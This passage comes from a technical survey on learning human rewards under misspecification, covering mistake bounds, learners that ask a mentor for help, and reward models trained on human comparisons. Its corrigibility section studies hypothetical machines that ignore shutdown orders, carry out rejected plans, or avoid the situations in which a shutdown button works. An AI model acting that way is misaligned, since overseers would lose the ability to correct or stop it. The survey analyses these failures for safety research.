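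Their experiments are more encouraging. In simulations, small errors in the model of human behaviour led to small errors in the learned reward. In three small grid worlds, simulated people were short-sighted or underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction. In a spacecraft-landing game, simulated players misjudged the power of the engines or were still learning to play. The researchers then collected games from ten real people, who often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity, and trained a model to imitate their play. The learned reward became more accurate as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation.

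However, these tests were fairly easy, because the learner had to find only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, and the improved models moved directly towards the right answer. A designer who corrects one bias but overlooks another cannot be sure that the correction will move the model in the right direction.

### Which errors a learner can tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) count a learned reward function as good enough if it ranks all possible plans in the same order as the true one. They show that an error in the human model is then harmless if and only if the person always behaves as the model predicts for someone with another reward function that gives the same ranking.

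For example, suppose the woman chooses more reliably than the assistant assumes. Her choices then look like those of someone whose rewards are all twice as large, so the assistant learns the doubled rewards. This error is harmless because doubling every reward doesn't change how plans rank. The ranking also stays the same if the assistant adds bonuses that cancel out over a whole sequence of events, or moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average. Skalse and Abate prove that, in a given environment, only combinations of these three changes always preserve the ranking.

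The later paper *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how large the remaining errors can be. Skalse and Abate object to the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use. Multiplying a reward function by 100 produces one that is far from the original by that measure, but it changes no decisions. A reward function with values near zero is close to its negative, but the two rank plans in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore adjust for scale and other irrelevant differences before measuring the distance, so that it is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all plans in the same order. They conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. They also criticise the log-concavity condition as opaque, because nobody has shown that it normally holds.

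A mild error can reverse a reward function. Suppose the woman has compared only rooms that differ by one decibel, and would choose the quieter one 50.5% of the time. The quieter room always appears second on her screen, and a slight habit of picking the first option lowers that figure to 49.5%. An assistant that doesn't know about the habit concludes, after enough choices, that she likes noise. This hardly matters for rooms one decibel apart, and for those rooms one could argue that the distance exaggerates the error. But if the assistant applies the same preference to a hotel beside a motorway, 40 decibels louder than the alternative, it will send her there every time.

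### Larger candidate sets

When the true reward function is missing from the list, the obvious remedy is to add more candidates. If the designer adds the fourth concern to the hotel example, there are 16 candidates and the halving algorithm makes at most four mistakes. The bound rises by only one mistake, and the algorithm avoids an error on every fourth trip.

Enlarging the list of candidates can raise the agnostic bound if the list still misses the target. Suppose the designer replaces the eight candidates with a million, and the best of them is still wrong on 100 trips. The bound on the expected number of mistakes rises from about 122 to 166. If the longer list contains the target, the bound falls to about 14.

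*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar asymmetry in simulations. In each round, a person who sometimes errs orders a robot to take one of ten actions. The robot estimates her reward function from her orders, then takes the action that is best for her under that estimate. If it considers irrelevant features as well as the real ones, it still gets more reward than a robot that always obeys. If it lacks some of the real features, it disobeys more than it should and can do worse than the obedient robot. The paper recommends erring toward too many features rather than too few.

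This advice has limits. A set of all conceivable reward functions must contain the target, but feedback on past tasks then gives no information about new ones, and an adversary can force a mistake on each new task. Checking every candidate also becomes impossible long before the set is that large. And a designer can't add a concern about stairs until they think of it or enough guests complain.

### Detecting that no candidate fits

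A learner can at least check whether its best candidate fits the feedback. In the example, the Bayesian assistant expected about four slips in 40 trips and saw ten. If its model were right, the probability of seeing ten or more would be about 0.5%, so the assistant has good reason to suspect that the model is wrong.

The check doesn't show what is wrong. If the assistant also estimates how reliable the woman is, it can conclude that she makes a mistake on a quarter of her trips, which fits the numbers perfectly. Offering her the same two rooms again would help, because a random mistake would rarely recur, while a concern about stairs would affect her choice every time. But a bad habit would also affect it every time, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate habits from preferences.

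Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. Their robot estimates the reward function under which the person's orders are most probable. When it has seen only one order, it will follow that order if any reward function it considers makes the ordered action best. If the robot would often disobey an order even when judging from that order alone, it is probably missing a feature.

Suppose a robot knows only the price of each room and assumes that the woman's reward rises or falls steadily with price. There are three rooms, at £40, £60 and £80, and she chooses the one at £60. No such reward function makes the middle room the best, so either she made a mistake or the room has some other advantage, such as a lift.

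The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten rounds in the experiment. For each order, it checks whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had heard. If the share of orders it would have obeyed is well below 100%, it keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise, it starts to use its own judgement. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

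The test can miss large gaps in the robot's set of features. If the robot knows ten features and has to choose among ten actions with randomly drawn features, each action is best under some reward function. The robot would have followed every order, so the test could never detect the gap, even if the person cared about a hundred other things.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a hypothetical example of another gap. A person always orders the better of two actions, but the robot's software treats the two as the same action. The robot predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test. When the trial period ends, it takes the worse action every time. If the better action was to shut down, the robot permanently ignores that instruction.

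### Keeping a minimum probability for every candidate

A designer can also keep the learner from becoming too confident by never letting a candidate's probability fall below a fixed minimum. This helps when the target changes. Suppose the woman's concerns change so that a candidate that had been wrong for years now matches them. Without a minimum, its weight may be so small that the assistant needs hundreds of corrections to recover. With eight candidates and a minimum of 1%, seven corrections that halve the leading candidate's weight are enough.

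The standard objection is that the learner then never stops making mistakes. Suppose the target is one of the original eight candidates, and the assistant follows a candidate drawn at random according to the candidates' probabilities. The total probability of the seven wrong candidates is always at least 7%. If each trip tests one of the three concerns, four of these seven lead to the wrong room on any given trip, so the assistant books the wrong room at least 4% of the time, or about 40 times in 1,000 trips. The halving algorithm makes at most three mistakes.

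Whether the objection applies depends on how the learner decides. In a weighted vote, seven candidates with 1% each can't outvote one with 93%, so the minimum probability causes no mistakes once the target is that far ahead. But if the learner maximises expected reward, a candidate with extreme values can affect its choices forever. If one candidate with a probability of 1% gives an action a reward of −1,000 and the others give it 5, the learner will never take that action if doing nothing is worth 0. The designer could ignore the minimum when choosing actions and use it only to judge how bad each choice would be if another candidate were right, but then the minimum would no longer make the learner's actions more cautious.

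None of this helps if the true reward function is not among the candidates. The minimum probability keeps the assistant from being certain that the woman cares about cost and noise, but the remaining probability goes to seven other candidates that also leave out stairs.

### When a machine should accept correction

A machine that is unsure whether its plan is good has a reason to let a person switch it off, because a person who understands the plan will switch the machine off only if the plan is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in 2017 for a simple model called the off-switch game. The proof assumes that the true reward function is among the machine's candidates and that the machine interprets the person's behaviour correctly.

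*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute over this idea between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI. In its example, an AI that is supposed to learn what people want plans to fill the universe with paperclips in their favourite colour, because all its candidate reward functions call for paperclips and differ only in the colour. The AI has a reason to ask people about colours, but nothing they say can convince it that they don't want paperclips. Once it has learned all it can about the colour, it has no reason to ask them anything.

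Carey gives a numerical example of the same problem. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct. In a tenth of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the machine's candidate values 2 and 54 instead. Both candidates then favour the risky action, so the machine takes it whatever the person orders. The action is worth −50 in 5% of all cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative however well the person gives her orders.

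A shutdown instruction doesn't help if the faulty machine decides whether to follow it, because both of its candidate reward functions rate carrying on as better than stopping. Carey then considers a machine that has to shut down when told to. The person can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys. This gives a reward of 1 in the 90% of cases without an error and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average.

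The solution fails again if the machine can avoid the situations in which the button works. A designer might give the machine the same reward for shutting down as it expected for carrying on. In Carey's example this is enough if avoiding the button slightly reduces the machine's reward, but not if it slightly increases it. He concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module whose code people can verify, and that the machine should have no incentive to remove it. Because Carey chose the error and its probability, his games show that these failures are possible but not how often they would happen. The possibility still matters, because a shutdown button is supposed to work when something else has failed.

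In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, one contributor replies that, as far as he knows, the creators of the off-switch game never claimed it would work under Carey's assumptions. He also doubts that perfect obedience is desirable, because an assistant that asked for approval before every small action would be useless. The post itself changes other assumptions of the game. One version has 100 rounds and two actions, worth −1 and 1. The machine proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to shut down, but it stays on because it may still find something better to propose. This problem disappears if the person can also say "wait".

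In the cases the post examines, machines that ignore a shutdown instruction usually pause or ask for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the person rejected. The post suggests that such machines may fail gracefully. This is somewhat reassuring when people make mistakes or their time is expensive. But it doesn't address Carey's example, in which a faulty machine carries out the rejected plan because the true reward function isn't among its candidates.

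Correction can also be weak when the true goal is among the candidates. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses an action that is best under both of two possible goals. Suppose it is the only best action under the true goal but one of two best actions under the other goal, and that people choose evenly among their best actions. A machine that starts with equal probabilities will give the true goal a probability of two thirds after seeing the action, even if it knows that the person never errs. If it started 90% sure of the wrong goal, it will still be 82% sure.

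In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell accepts that a machine with missing features can end up "confidently wrong". He thinks a machine should rely more on its own judgement the better its designers have identified the features that matter for the decision. A self-driving car, for example, shouldn't necessarily wait for instructions from a passenger who hasn't been watching the road. When the designers are less sure, he recommends that the machine defer for a long initial period. A machine that also has to learn which features are missing needs a much larger set of candidates, so people have to give it more information before it becomes useful.

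## Asking for help instead of making a mistake

A limit of ten mistakes is reassuring only if people can undo them. The woman can cancel ten wrong hotel bookings, but if an assistant orders ten lunches containing something she is severely allergic to, the first one may kill her. When a mistake would be irreversible, the assistant can ask before it acts.

### Acting only when the candidates agree

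Suppose the target is one of N candidates and the woman's answers are always right. In each round, the assistant does the following:

1. Look for an action that every consistent candidate accepts.
2. If there is one, take it without asking.
3. If there is none, ask the woman what she wants, do it, and delete every candidate that rejects her answer.

The assistant never makes a mistake, because it acts on its own only when an action is acceptable under every consistent candidate, and the target is one of them. It asks the woman only when no such action exists, so her answer is unacceptable under at least one consistent candidate, which is then eliminated. The target is never eliminated, so the assistant asks at most N − 1 questions.

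In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) proved this bound for a learner that predicts the outputs of an unknown function. In their KWIK framework, an adversary picks the function from a known class and then chooses the inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either predicts the output to within ε or says "I don't know" and observes the output, possibly with noise. A single inaccurate prediction makes the run a failure. The learner must fail with probability at most δ and say "I don't know" no more than a fixed number of times.

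In one of their examples, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other regular is there to keep the peace. With 20 regulars, more than a million groups could turn up, but there are only 20 × 19 = 380 pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The owner therefore has to say "I don't know" at most 379 times. An owner who used the halving algorithm would make at most eight wrong predictions.

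Learners that guess can also keep repeating a mistake. Li and colleagues describe a traveller who repeatedly chooses between three routes. The cost of each stretch of road is a weighted sum of three features, and the traveller doesn't know the weights. She tries the shortest route and finds weights that fit the costs she observes. Under these weights the other routes seem to cost more, so she never tries them, although one is cheaper. A more careful traveller would notice that her data doesn't determine the cost of one stretch on the cheaper route, and would try that route. If there are d features and she observes costs exactly, she chooses a route other than the cheapest at most d times.

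### Why asking can take many more rounds

If a learner never errs and asks at most B questions, we can make it guess instead of asking, and it will make at most B mistakes. But a learner that makes at most B mistakes can't always be turned into one that never errs and asks at most B questions. In the example with a thousand hotels, one of them bad, the halving algorithm made one mistake. An assistant that must never book the bad hotel has to ask about every new hotel its colleague suggests, because there is always a candidate that fits the answers so far and rejects that hotel. If the colleague leaves the bad hotel until last, the assistant asks 999 questions.

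*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) gives the same kind of example with N = 2ⁿ candidates. A learner that is allowed no mistakes can need 2ⁿ − 1 questions, even though log₂ N is only n.

The gap can also be huge when the candidates have more structure. Suppose the woman rejects a room if it has any of certain defects, and the assistant knows 20 possible defects but not which ones she minds. There are about a million candidates, so the halving algorithm makes at most 20 mistakes. Now suppose she minds all 20, and every room on offer has exactly ten of them. Each time the assistant sees a new room, she might still accept it, because she might mind only the ten defects it lacks. Her earlier rejections don't rule this out, because every other room has at least one of those ten defects. The assistant therefore has to ask about all 184,756 possible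 rooms. Li and colleagues mention the reverse problem, in which every feature on a list must be present. With n features, a learner that guesses makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while one that asks may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions.

This assistant can do better by refusing any room it is unsure about. If the woman objects whenever it refuses a good room, each objection shows that she accepts at least one defect the assistant was unsure about. With 20 defects, it refuses at most 20 good rooms and never books a bad one. Sayedi and colleagues improve on this by having the assistant ask when a room has exactly one doubtful defect and refuse when it has two or more. A question settles one defect and a mistaken refusal settles at least two, so the assistant makes at most ten mistakes, and its mistakes and questions together never exceed 20. This works only if refusing is safe, which it is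 not for a surgeon halfway through an operation.

### Allowing a few mistakes

For yes/no decisions, Sayedi and colleagues show that allowing even one mistake greatly reduces the number of questions. Their learner counts the consistent candidates on each side. If the smaller group has at least √N members, the learner asks for help; otherwise it follows the majority.

Each question before the first mistake eliminates at least √N candidates, so there are at most √N such questions. If the majority is wrong, only the smaller group survives, with fewer than √N members. From then on, the learner asks whenever they disagree, which takes fewer than √N further questions. The total is at most 2√N, or 63 for a thousand candidates, compared with 999 if no mistakes are allowed. In general, a learner that may make k mistakes needs at most

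(k + 1) N^(1/(k+1))

questions, which is 30 for two mistakes and 22 for three. Sayedi and colleagues compare this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. The building has N floors, and the player has k + 1 eggs to break.

This approach suits errors that are serious but reversible. In the hotel example, the smaller group has only one member until the assistant makes its mistake, so the assistant doesn't ask for help, and its one permitted mistake is booking the bad hotel.

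### Choosing the questions

So far, the tasks have determined what the assistant asks about. Suppose it has a list of a thousand possible maximum prices, and its colleague suggests rooms in order of price, starting with the cheapest. Each answer may rule out only one candidate, so the assistant may need 999 questions. If it can choose which prices to ask about, ten questions are enough, using the same binary search that found what a quiet room was worth to the woman. Choosing the questions doesn't help with the bad hotel, because asking about any one hotel may still rule out only one candidate.

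Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, apply the idea to tasks with H steps, in which each action is either good or bad. The learner first explores the environment without feedback and records the situations and actions it encounters. It then selects some of these and asks a person to label each one good or bad. Finally, it plans using the labels and its records.

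To select the questions, the learner considers all the models of the person's answers that nearly agree on the cases already selected. It adds the case on which these models differ most, then repeats. It doesn't need any answers to do this, so it can send the person all the questions at once.

Kong and Yang assume that the person's way of answering belongs to a known class. They also assume that for every case, the probability of the answer "good" differs from 50% by more than a margin Δ. If the person is right at least 80% of the time, Δ is about 0.3. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of questions is then at most of the order

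H × dim² / Δ²,

where dim measures the complexity of the class and is of order d for a weighted sum of d features. The bound doesn't depend on how complex the environment is or how close to optimal the final plan has to be. This is because, with high probability, the learner gets every label in its records right. It can then improve its plan by exploring more, without asking many more questions. The person's reliability matters a lot, however. If she is right only 55% of the time, the bound is 36 times as large as at 80%.

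In a small simulation, the learner needed about 70 questions to find a plan within 0.02 of the best, compared with about 200 when it didn't choose the questions. But the learner explores before anyone has told it which actions are bad, so the method saves the person's time but doesn't prevent harm during exploration. Kong and Yang also give a version that plans from existing records, with the same bound on the number of questions, which would suit cases where exploring is dangerous.

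### Delegating to an adviser

Exploration is especially dangerous if an action can have permanent effects. Suppose a machine has two switches, one of which destroys it, and nothing indicates which. The only way to learn more is to try a switch, which may destroy the machine. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls such dangers traps. Without further assumptions, no learner can guarantee that its average loss will tend to zero when there may be traps, even if the list of possible environments is finite. Most guarantees in reinforcement learning assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes are acceptable during training.

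Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, lets the learner hand over any decision to an adviser. The adviser has to meet two conditions:

- It never takes an action that permanently reduces what the learner can achieve in the long run.
- In every situation, it has more than some fixed probability ε of choosing a nearly optimal action.

The adviser can therefore choose badly most of the time, as long as the damage is temporary.

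The learner has a list of N possible environments, each with a finite number of states, and knows how the adviser would behave in each. It observes the rewards itself. At regular intervals, it draws one environment at random according to their current probabilities and works out which actions would be nearly optimal there. Roughly speaking, it takes such an action only if the adviser might have taken it in every environment still on the list. Otherwise it delegates to the adviser and uses the adviser's choice to update the probabilities. Any action the adviser might have taken is safe, because the adviser never does anything disastrous.

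Over n rounds, the regret is at most of the order n^(3/4). The average loss per round is therefore at most of the order 1/n^(1/4), and halving this bound takes sixteen times as many rounds. Kosoy's proof also implies that, outside unlikely cases, the number of delegations grows no faster than n^(1/4) × log N / ε. The logarithm appears because each delegation gives the learner some information about which environment is the true one, and the learner needs at most log N of it in total.

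This learner sees the rewards, which makes its task easier than learning what a person wants. In an earlier version of the model, only the adviser could see the rewards. The regret was of order n^(2/3), but the adviser had to be more likely to choose the best action than any other action.

Kosoy calls the conditions on the adviser unrealistic for humans. The conditions also rule out using AI to prevent catastrophes, the application Kosoy cares about most, because the adviser must already be able to avoid every catastrophe.

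### Asking about unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that can ask a human mentor for help and doesn't need a list of possible environments. The reward in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the learner's chance of surviving every round is the product of these rewards. A low average risk isn't enough, because a machine that is 99.9% safe each day has only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand days. The goal is for the learner's total risk to approach the mentor's while the share of rounds in which it asks for help falls to zero. The learner never observes the risks, and it finds out what the mentor would do only when it asks.

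The analysis assumes that the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations. If two situations are a distance x apart, replacing the mentor's action in one with the mentor's action from the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × x, for some constant L. For example, a speed that is right for one bend in the road should be nearly as safe on a similar bend.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a learner that asks in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one. In their proof, situations are points on a line, which an adversary divides into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one doesn't help the learner find the safe action in any other section.

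Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the learner is wrong about half the time in those sections. A wrong action carries an average risk of only one in 40,000, but the learner takes around 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of survival is at most about one in 77,000.

To avoid this, the learner needs to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension. A weaker condition on the class is enough if the adversary can't choose each situation exactly. The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of the class and picks a policy at random according to the weights. It asks the mentor in two cases:

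- It asks at random in a small share of rounds, and uses the answers to update the weights.
- It asks if the mentor has never recommended the chosen action in a similar enough situation.

The weights limit how many mistakes the learner makes, as in the weighted majority algorithm. The second check limits how dangerous each mistake can be, because the learner acts without asking for help only if the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar situation.

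If n numbers describe each situation and there are T rounds, the extra risk is on the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms and other factors. For a million rounds and n = 1, these expressions give an extra risk of 1% and 100,000 questions. For n = 10, they give 52% and about 720,000 questions, and reducing the share of rounds with questions to 10% would take 10⁴² rounds. Safe learning is therefore possible in principle, but the guarantee is too weak to use when more than a few numbers describe each situation.

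The comparison with the mentor is also more lenient than it looks, because Plaut and colleagues evaluate the mentor in the situations that the learner encounters. If the learner drives onto an icy road that the mentor would have avoided, the comparison covers only how each handles the ice. It is an open problem whether a learner can have similar guarantees when its actions can permanently change its situation.

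### Imitating a demonstrator who can take over

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) allows permanent effects of this kind. Its learner has a finite or countably infinite list of models of the demonstrator's behavior, one of which must be exactly right, and gives each a probability based on the actions it has seen. The learner doesn't try to find out what the demonstrator wants.

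In each round, the learner considers the most probable models and finds the lowest probability that any of them gives to each action. It takes each action with that probability, and lets the demonstrator act with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives a 60% probability that the woman has soup and 40% that she has curry, while another gives 30% and 70%. The learner orders soup with probability 30% and curry with probability 40%, and asks her the remaining 30% of the time. If the models gave identical probabilities, it would never ask.

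A parameter α determines how many models the learner considers. If the true model starts with probability w, the chance that the learner ever leaves it out is at most α/w. Cohen and colleagues also prove that if you add up the cubes of the probabilities of asking in every round, the expected total is at most

A × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where A is the number of actions. The sum is finite, so the learner asks less and less often, although it may never stop completely.

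One test of the learner simulates a travel agency that recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The list has 531,441 models of the employee who normally chooses the restaurants. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, the learner asked her an average of 487 times, for roughly 4% of the clients' requests. Clients leave if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes, but none left. If all models start out equally probable, the formula gives a bound of about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so it doesn't explain this result.

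The learner can also keep disasters unlikely. If an event would have been improbable enough with the demonstrator in charge, it stays improbable when the learner takes over, unless the learner drops the true model, which is unlikely. However, the bound falls only with roughly the cube of the logarithm of the event's original probability, so it is useful only for events that the demonstrator would almost never cause.

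### Conditions that remain

All these methods let the learner act alone when its candidates agree, so they fail if the candidates share an error. In the hotel example, none of the eight candidates accounts for stairs, so an assistant that asks only when they disagree would book the room up two flights without asking. Li and colleagues want the limit on questions to hold even if the target is missing from the candidates, but they don't require correct answers in that case. *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning* allows for candidates that only approximate the truth. That helps when one of them is nearly right, but none of the eight is nearly right about stairs. Cohen and colleagues accept that an exact model of the demonstrator is often infeasible.

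The adviser's answers must also be right, because a wrong one can delete the target, and the other candidates may then agree on a harmful action. Repeating a question guards only against random errors, and it takes time. Li and colleagues' formula implies that about 1,060 answers are enough to estimate the woman's rate of yes answers to within five percentage points, with 99% confidence. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build the system if no such mentor exists.

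The answer also has to arrive in time. In these models, nothing changes while the learner waits for it. But a car at 110 km/h travels about 150 metres in the five seconds a driver might need to look up and take over. Such a system needs a safe action to take while it waits, such as slowing down, and it has to determine without asking that the action is safe.

Finally, people need to have time to answer the questions. In the hotel example, preventing one bad stay may take 999 questions, which is worthwhile only if the stay would be worse than answering them all. In a result that doesn't cover traps, *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) accounts for the time it takes to estimate a reward, for instance by asking people. When this time is the main source of delay, the regret bound grows with the cube root of the time, so a query that takes eight times as long roughly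 doubles the bound.

The timing of the questions can matter as much as their number. Cohen and colleagues describe work by Hoque and others, who noticed that people often find it easier to answer several questions in a row than to be interrupted repeatedly. Their learner starts asking when its estimated error rises above one threshold and keeps asking until the estimate falls below a lower one. It asks more questions in total but interrupts the person less often.

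## How reward models in use compare with the conditions

An assistant that asks before it acts takes up someone's time with every question. A language model in training produces far more answers than people could judge, so developers collect judgements in advance and train a reward model to predict them. These predictions then replace human judgements for the rest of the training.

### How a reward model is built and trained

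A designer usually builds a reward model from an existing language model. This is a transformer, a kind of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Its last layer normally scores every token that could come next. The designer replaces that layer with one that produces a single number, so the network takes a question with an answer and returns a reward.

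The training data consists of pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the better one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard method. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability that a person prefers the first answer, and training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it tries to reduce the loss

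ln(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))).

Suppose the network gives the chosen answer a reward of 1.0 and the rejected answer a reward of 0.4. The formula gives the person's choice a probability of about 65%, and the loss is 0.44. If the rewards were swapped, the loss would be 1.04. After each batch of pairs, gradient descent changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Pairs in which the person's choice had a low probability affect this change more.

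In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using only this loss. They gathered 40 million pairs and trained on 26 million of them. The first stage produced about a million pairs. People checked some of the labels using search engines and other tools, and language models labelled further pairs after seeing similar ones with human labels. The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs and involved no people.

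Developers use a finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that its answers get higher rewards.

### The size of the candidate set

The candidate set contains every reward function that the network can compute. By the same count as before, log₂ N is at most bP for a network with P parameters of b bits each. For 7 billion parameters of 16 bits, the bound is about 1.1 × 10¹¹ mistakes, which would take a person about 3,500 years to correct at one per second.

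Noisy comparisons increase the number needed. If every wrong candidate predicts 40% where the target predicts 60%, the earlier formula gives about 3.8 trillion comparisons. Liu and colleagues had 26 million. There are at most 2^(26 million) ways to label that many pairs, while an 8-billion-parameter network has up to 2^(128 billion) possible settings at 16 bits per parameter. The labels therefore can't identify a single setting, and settings that rank all the pairs the same way may rank other answers differently.

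Yet reward models trained on this much data judge most new pairs correctly. The bound covers every target in the set and every order of tasks, including targets that assign rewards in no pattern, so it doesn't predict these models' errors. People's judgements follow patterns, many of which the language model has already learned from ordinary text. In the earlier bound for unequal weights, log₂(1/p), this would correspond to a target with a fairly large starting weight p. Nobody knows how to calculate p for a real network, so this is a plausible explanation but not a guarantee.

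The count includes many settings that compute the same function. For example, reordering the units within a layer changes the setting but not the rewards. In a network with 32 layers of 14,000 units each, allowing for these reorderings lowers log₂ N by about 5.5 million, which is only 0.005% of the total.

Training fewer parameters lowers the bound much more. If the designer trains only a final layer with 4,096 weights, log₂ N is at most 65,536. But the bound then applies only if the target is a weighted sum of 4,096 features the language model already computes, and there is less reason to believe that it is.

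### One network instead of a vote

The logarithmic bounds come from algorithms that keep a weight for every candidate, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single network. The log₂ N bound therefore wouldn't apply to this training even if every other condition held. Gradient descent resembles the learner that follows a single consistent candidate, except that its network may be inconsistent with some of the feedback.

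The perceptron's mistake bound, which depends on a margin and not on the number of features, comes closer to fitting reward models in use. If training changes only the final layer, each comparison adds a multiple of the chosen answer's features to the weights and subtracts the same multiple of the rejected answer's features, which is a softer version of the perceptron's update. If training also changes the earlier layers, the features change during training and the proof of the perceptron's bound no longer works.

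The weight rule of Joshi and colleagues also has to search all possible answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, which is too many to search even for a single reward model. Best-of-n selection considers only the few answers that a language model generates.

In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that judges answers using a library of criteria and checking tools. Given ten answers to each problem in a set of school mathematics problems, it chose a correct one 97.8% of the time. A perfect judge would have scored 97.9%, because the other 2.1% of problems had no correct answer among the ten. On a harder set of programming tasks, the model fell much further short of a perfect judge.

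### Whether one reward function can represent many people

The train and hotel examples had one woman and one target, but the labels for a reward model usually come from many people, and they disagree. In OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, two labellers preferred the same answer only about 73% of the time.

Disagreement among labellers limits how well any single reward function can match their choices. Suppose a share q of labellers prefers one answer in a pair and the rest prefer the other. Two labellers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If q is the same for every pair, 73% agreement means that q is about 84%, so a reward function that always ranks the majority's choice higher matches 84% of individual labels. If the labellers are instead unanimous about 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, it matches only 73%. Every other pattern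 of disagreement gives a figure between these two. Even the best reward function therefore disagrees with between 16% and 27% of individual labels.

Reward models score lower than this on real preferences, though the people and questions are different. Liu and colleagues tested their reward models on human choices from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). One 8-billion-parameter model predicted 70.6% of the choices, compared with 67.7% for GPT-4o, an older general-purpose language model used as a judge. Some of the remaining errors must come from disagreement between people, but we can't tell how many from the scores alone.

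A reward function may not be able to side with the majority. Suppose three annotators rank three dishes from best to worst. The first ranks them soup, curry, salad, the second curry, salad, soup, and the third salad, soup, curry. Two of the three prefer soup to curry, two prefer curry to salad, and two prefer salad to soup. No reward function can match all three majorities, because soup would need a higher reward than itself. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that such cycles can arise even when every annotator is consistent.

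The Bradley–Terry fit then depends on which questions the designer asked, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows with a similar trio. Suppose the designer never asks the colleagues to compare soup with curry. In the resulting data, curry beats salad two thirds of the time, and salad beats soup equally often. The model fits this data perfectly by scoring curry ln 2 above salad and salad ln 2 above soup. It predicts that 80% of people prefer curry to soup, when only a third do. If the designer had left out a different pair, soup or salad would have ranked first.

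It is unclear how common such cycles are. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of annotators grows. This can't hold for every set of answers and every distribution of opinion. With three answers and all six rankings equally likely, the chance of a majority cycle approaches about 9% as the number of annotators grows.

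A designer might prefer to find the groups within the pool and learn a reward function for each. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons of two answers can't, in general, identify the groups. For example, half the staff in one office might rank soup first, curry second and salad last, while the other half rank them in reverse. In a second office, all six rankings might be equally common. Every pair of dishes splits both offices evenly, so if each person compares only one pair, the data looks the same. But curry is nobody's favourite in the first office and the favourite of a third of the staff in the second. Asking people to rank all three dishes would reveal the difference.

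Another option is to stop looking for a single reward function. The colleagues could draw one of the three dishes at random each day, and no fixed dish would beat the draw by majority vote. Researchers have extended this idea to language models by training them against a model of pairwise preferences instead of a reward. A network that compares two answers can represent a cycle, but as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes, the computation needed to rank answers grows with the square of their number. Ranking 16 answers by comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons, while a reward model needs only 16 scores.

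The mistake bounds don't apply to this kind of solution without a new definition of a mistake, because the same outcome can be a mistake for one person and not for another. If the draw results in salad, that is a mistake for the colleague who wanted soup but not for the one who wanted salad.

### Tests of the Bradley–Terry assumption

Even for one person, the Bradley–Terry model requires more than a consistent ranking. If she prefers A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, she must prefer A to C about 78% of the time under the model. A much larger family of models, in which people compare fixed rewards plus independent random errors, still requires her to prefer A to C at least 70% of the time, the larger of the two rates. Researchers call this condition strong stochastic transitivity.

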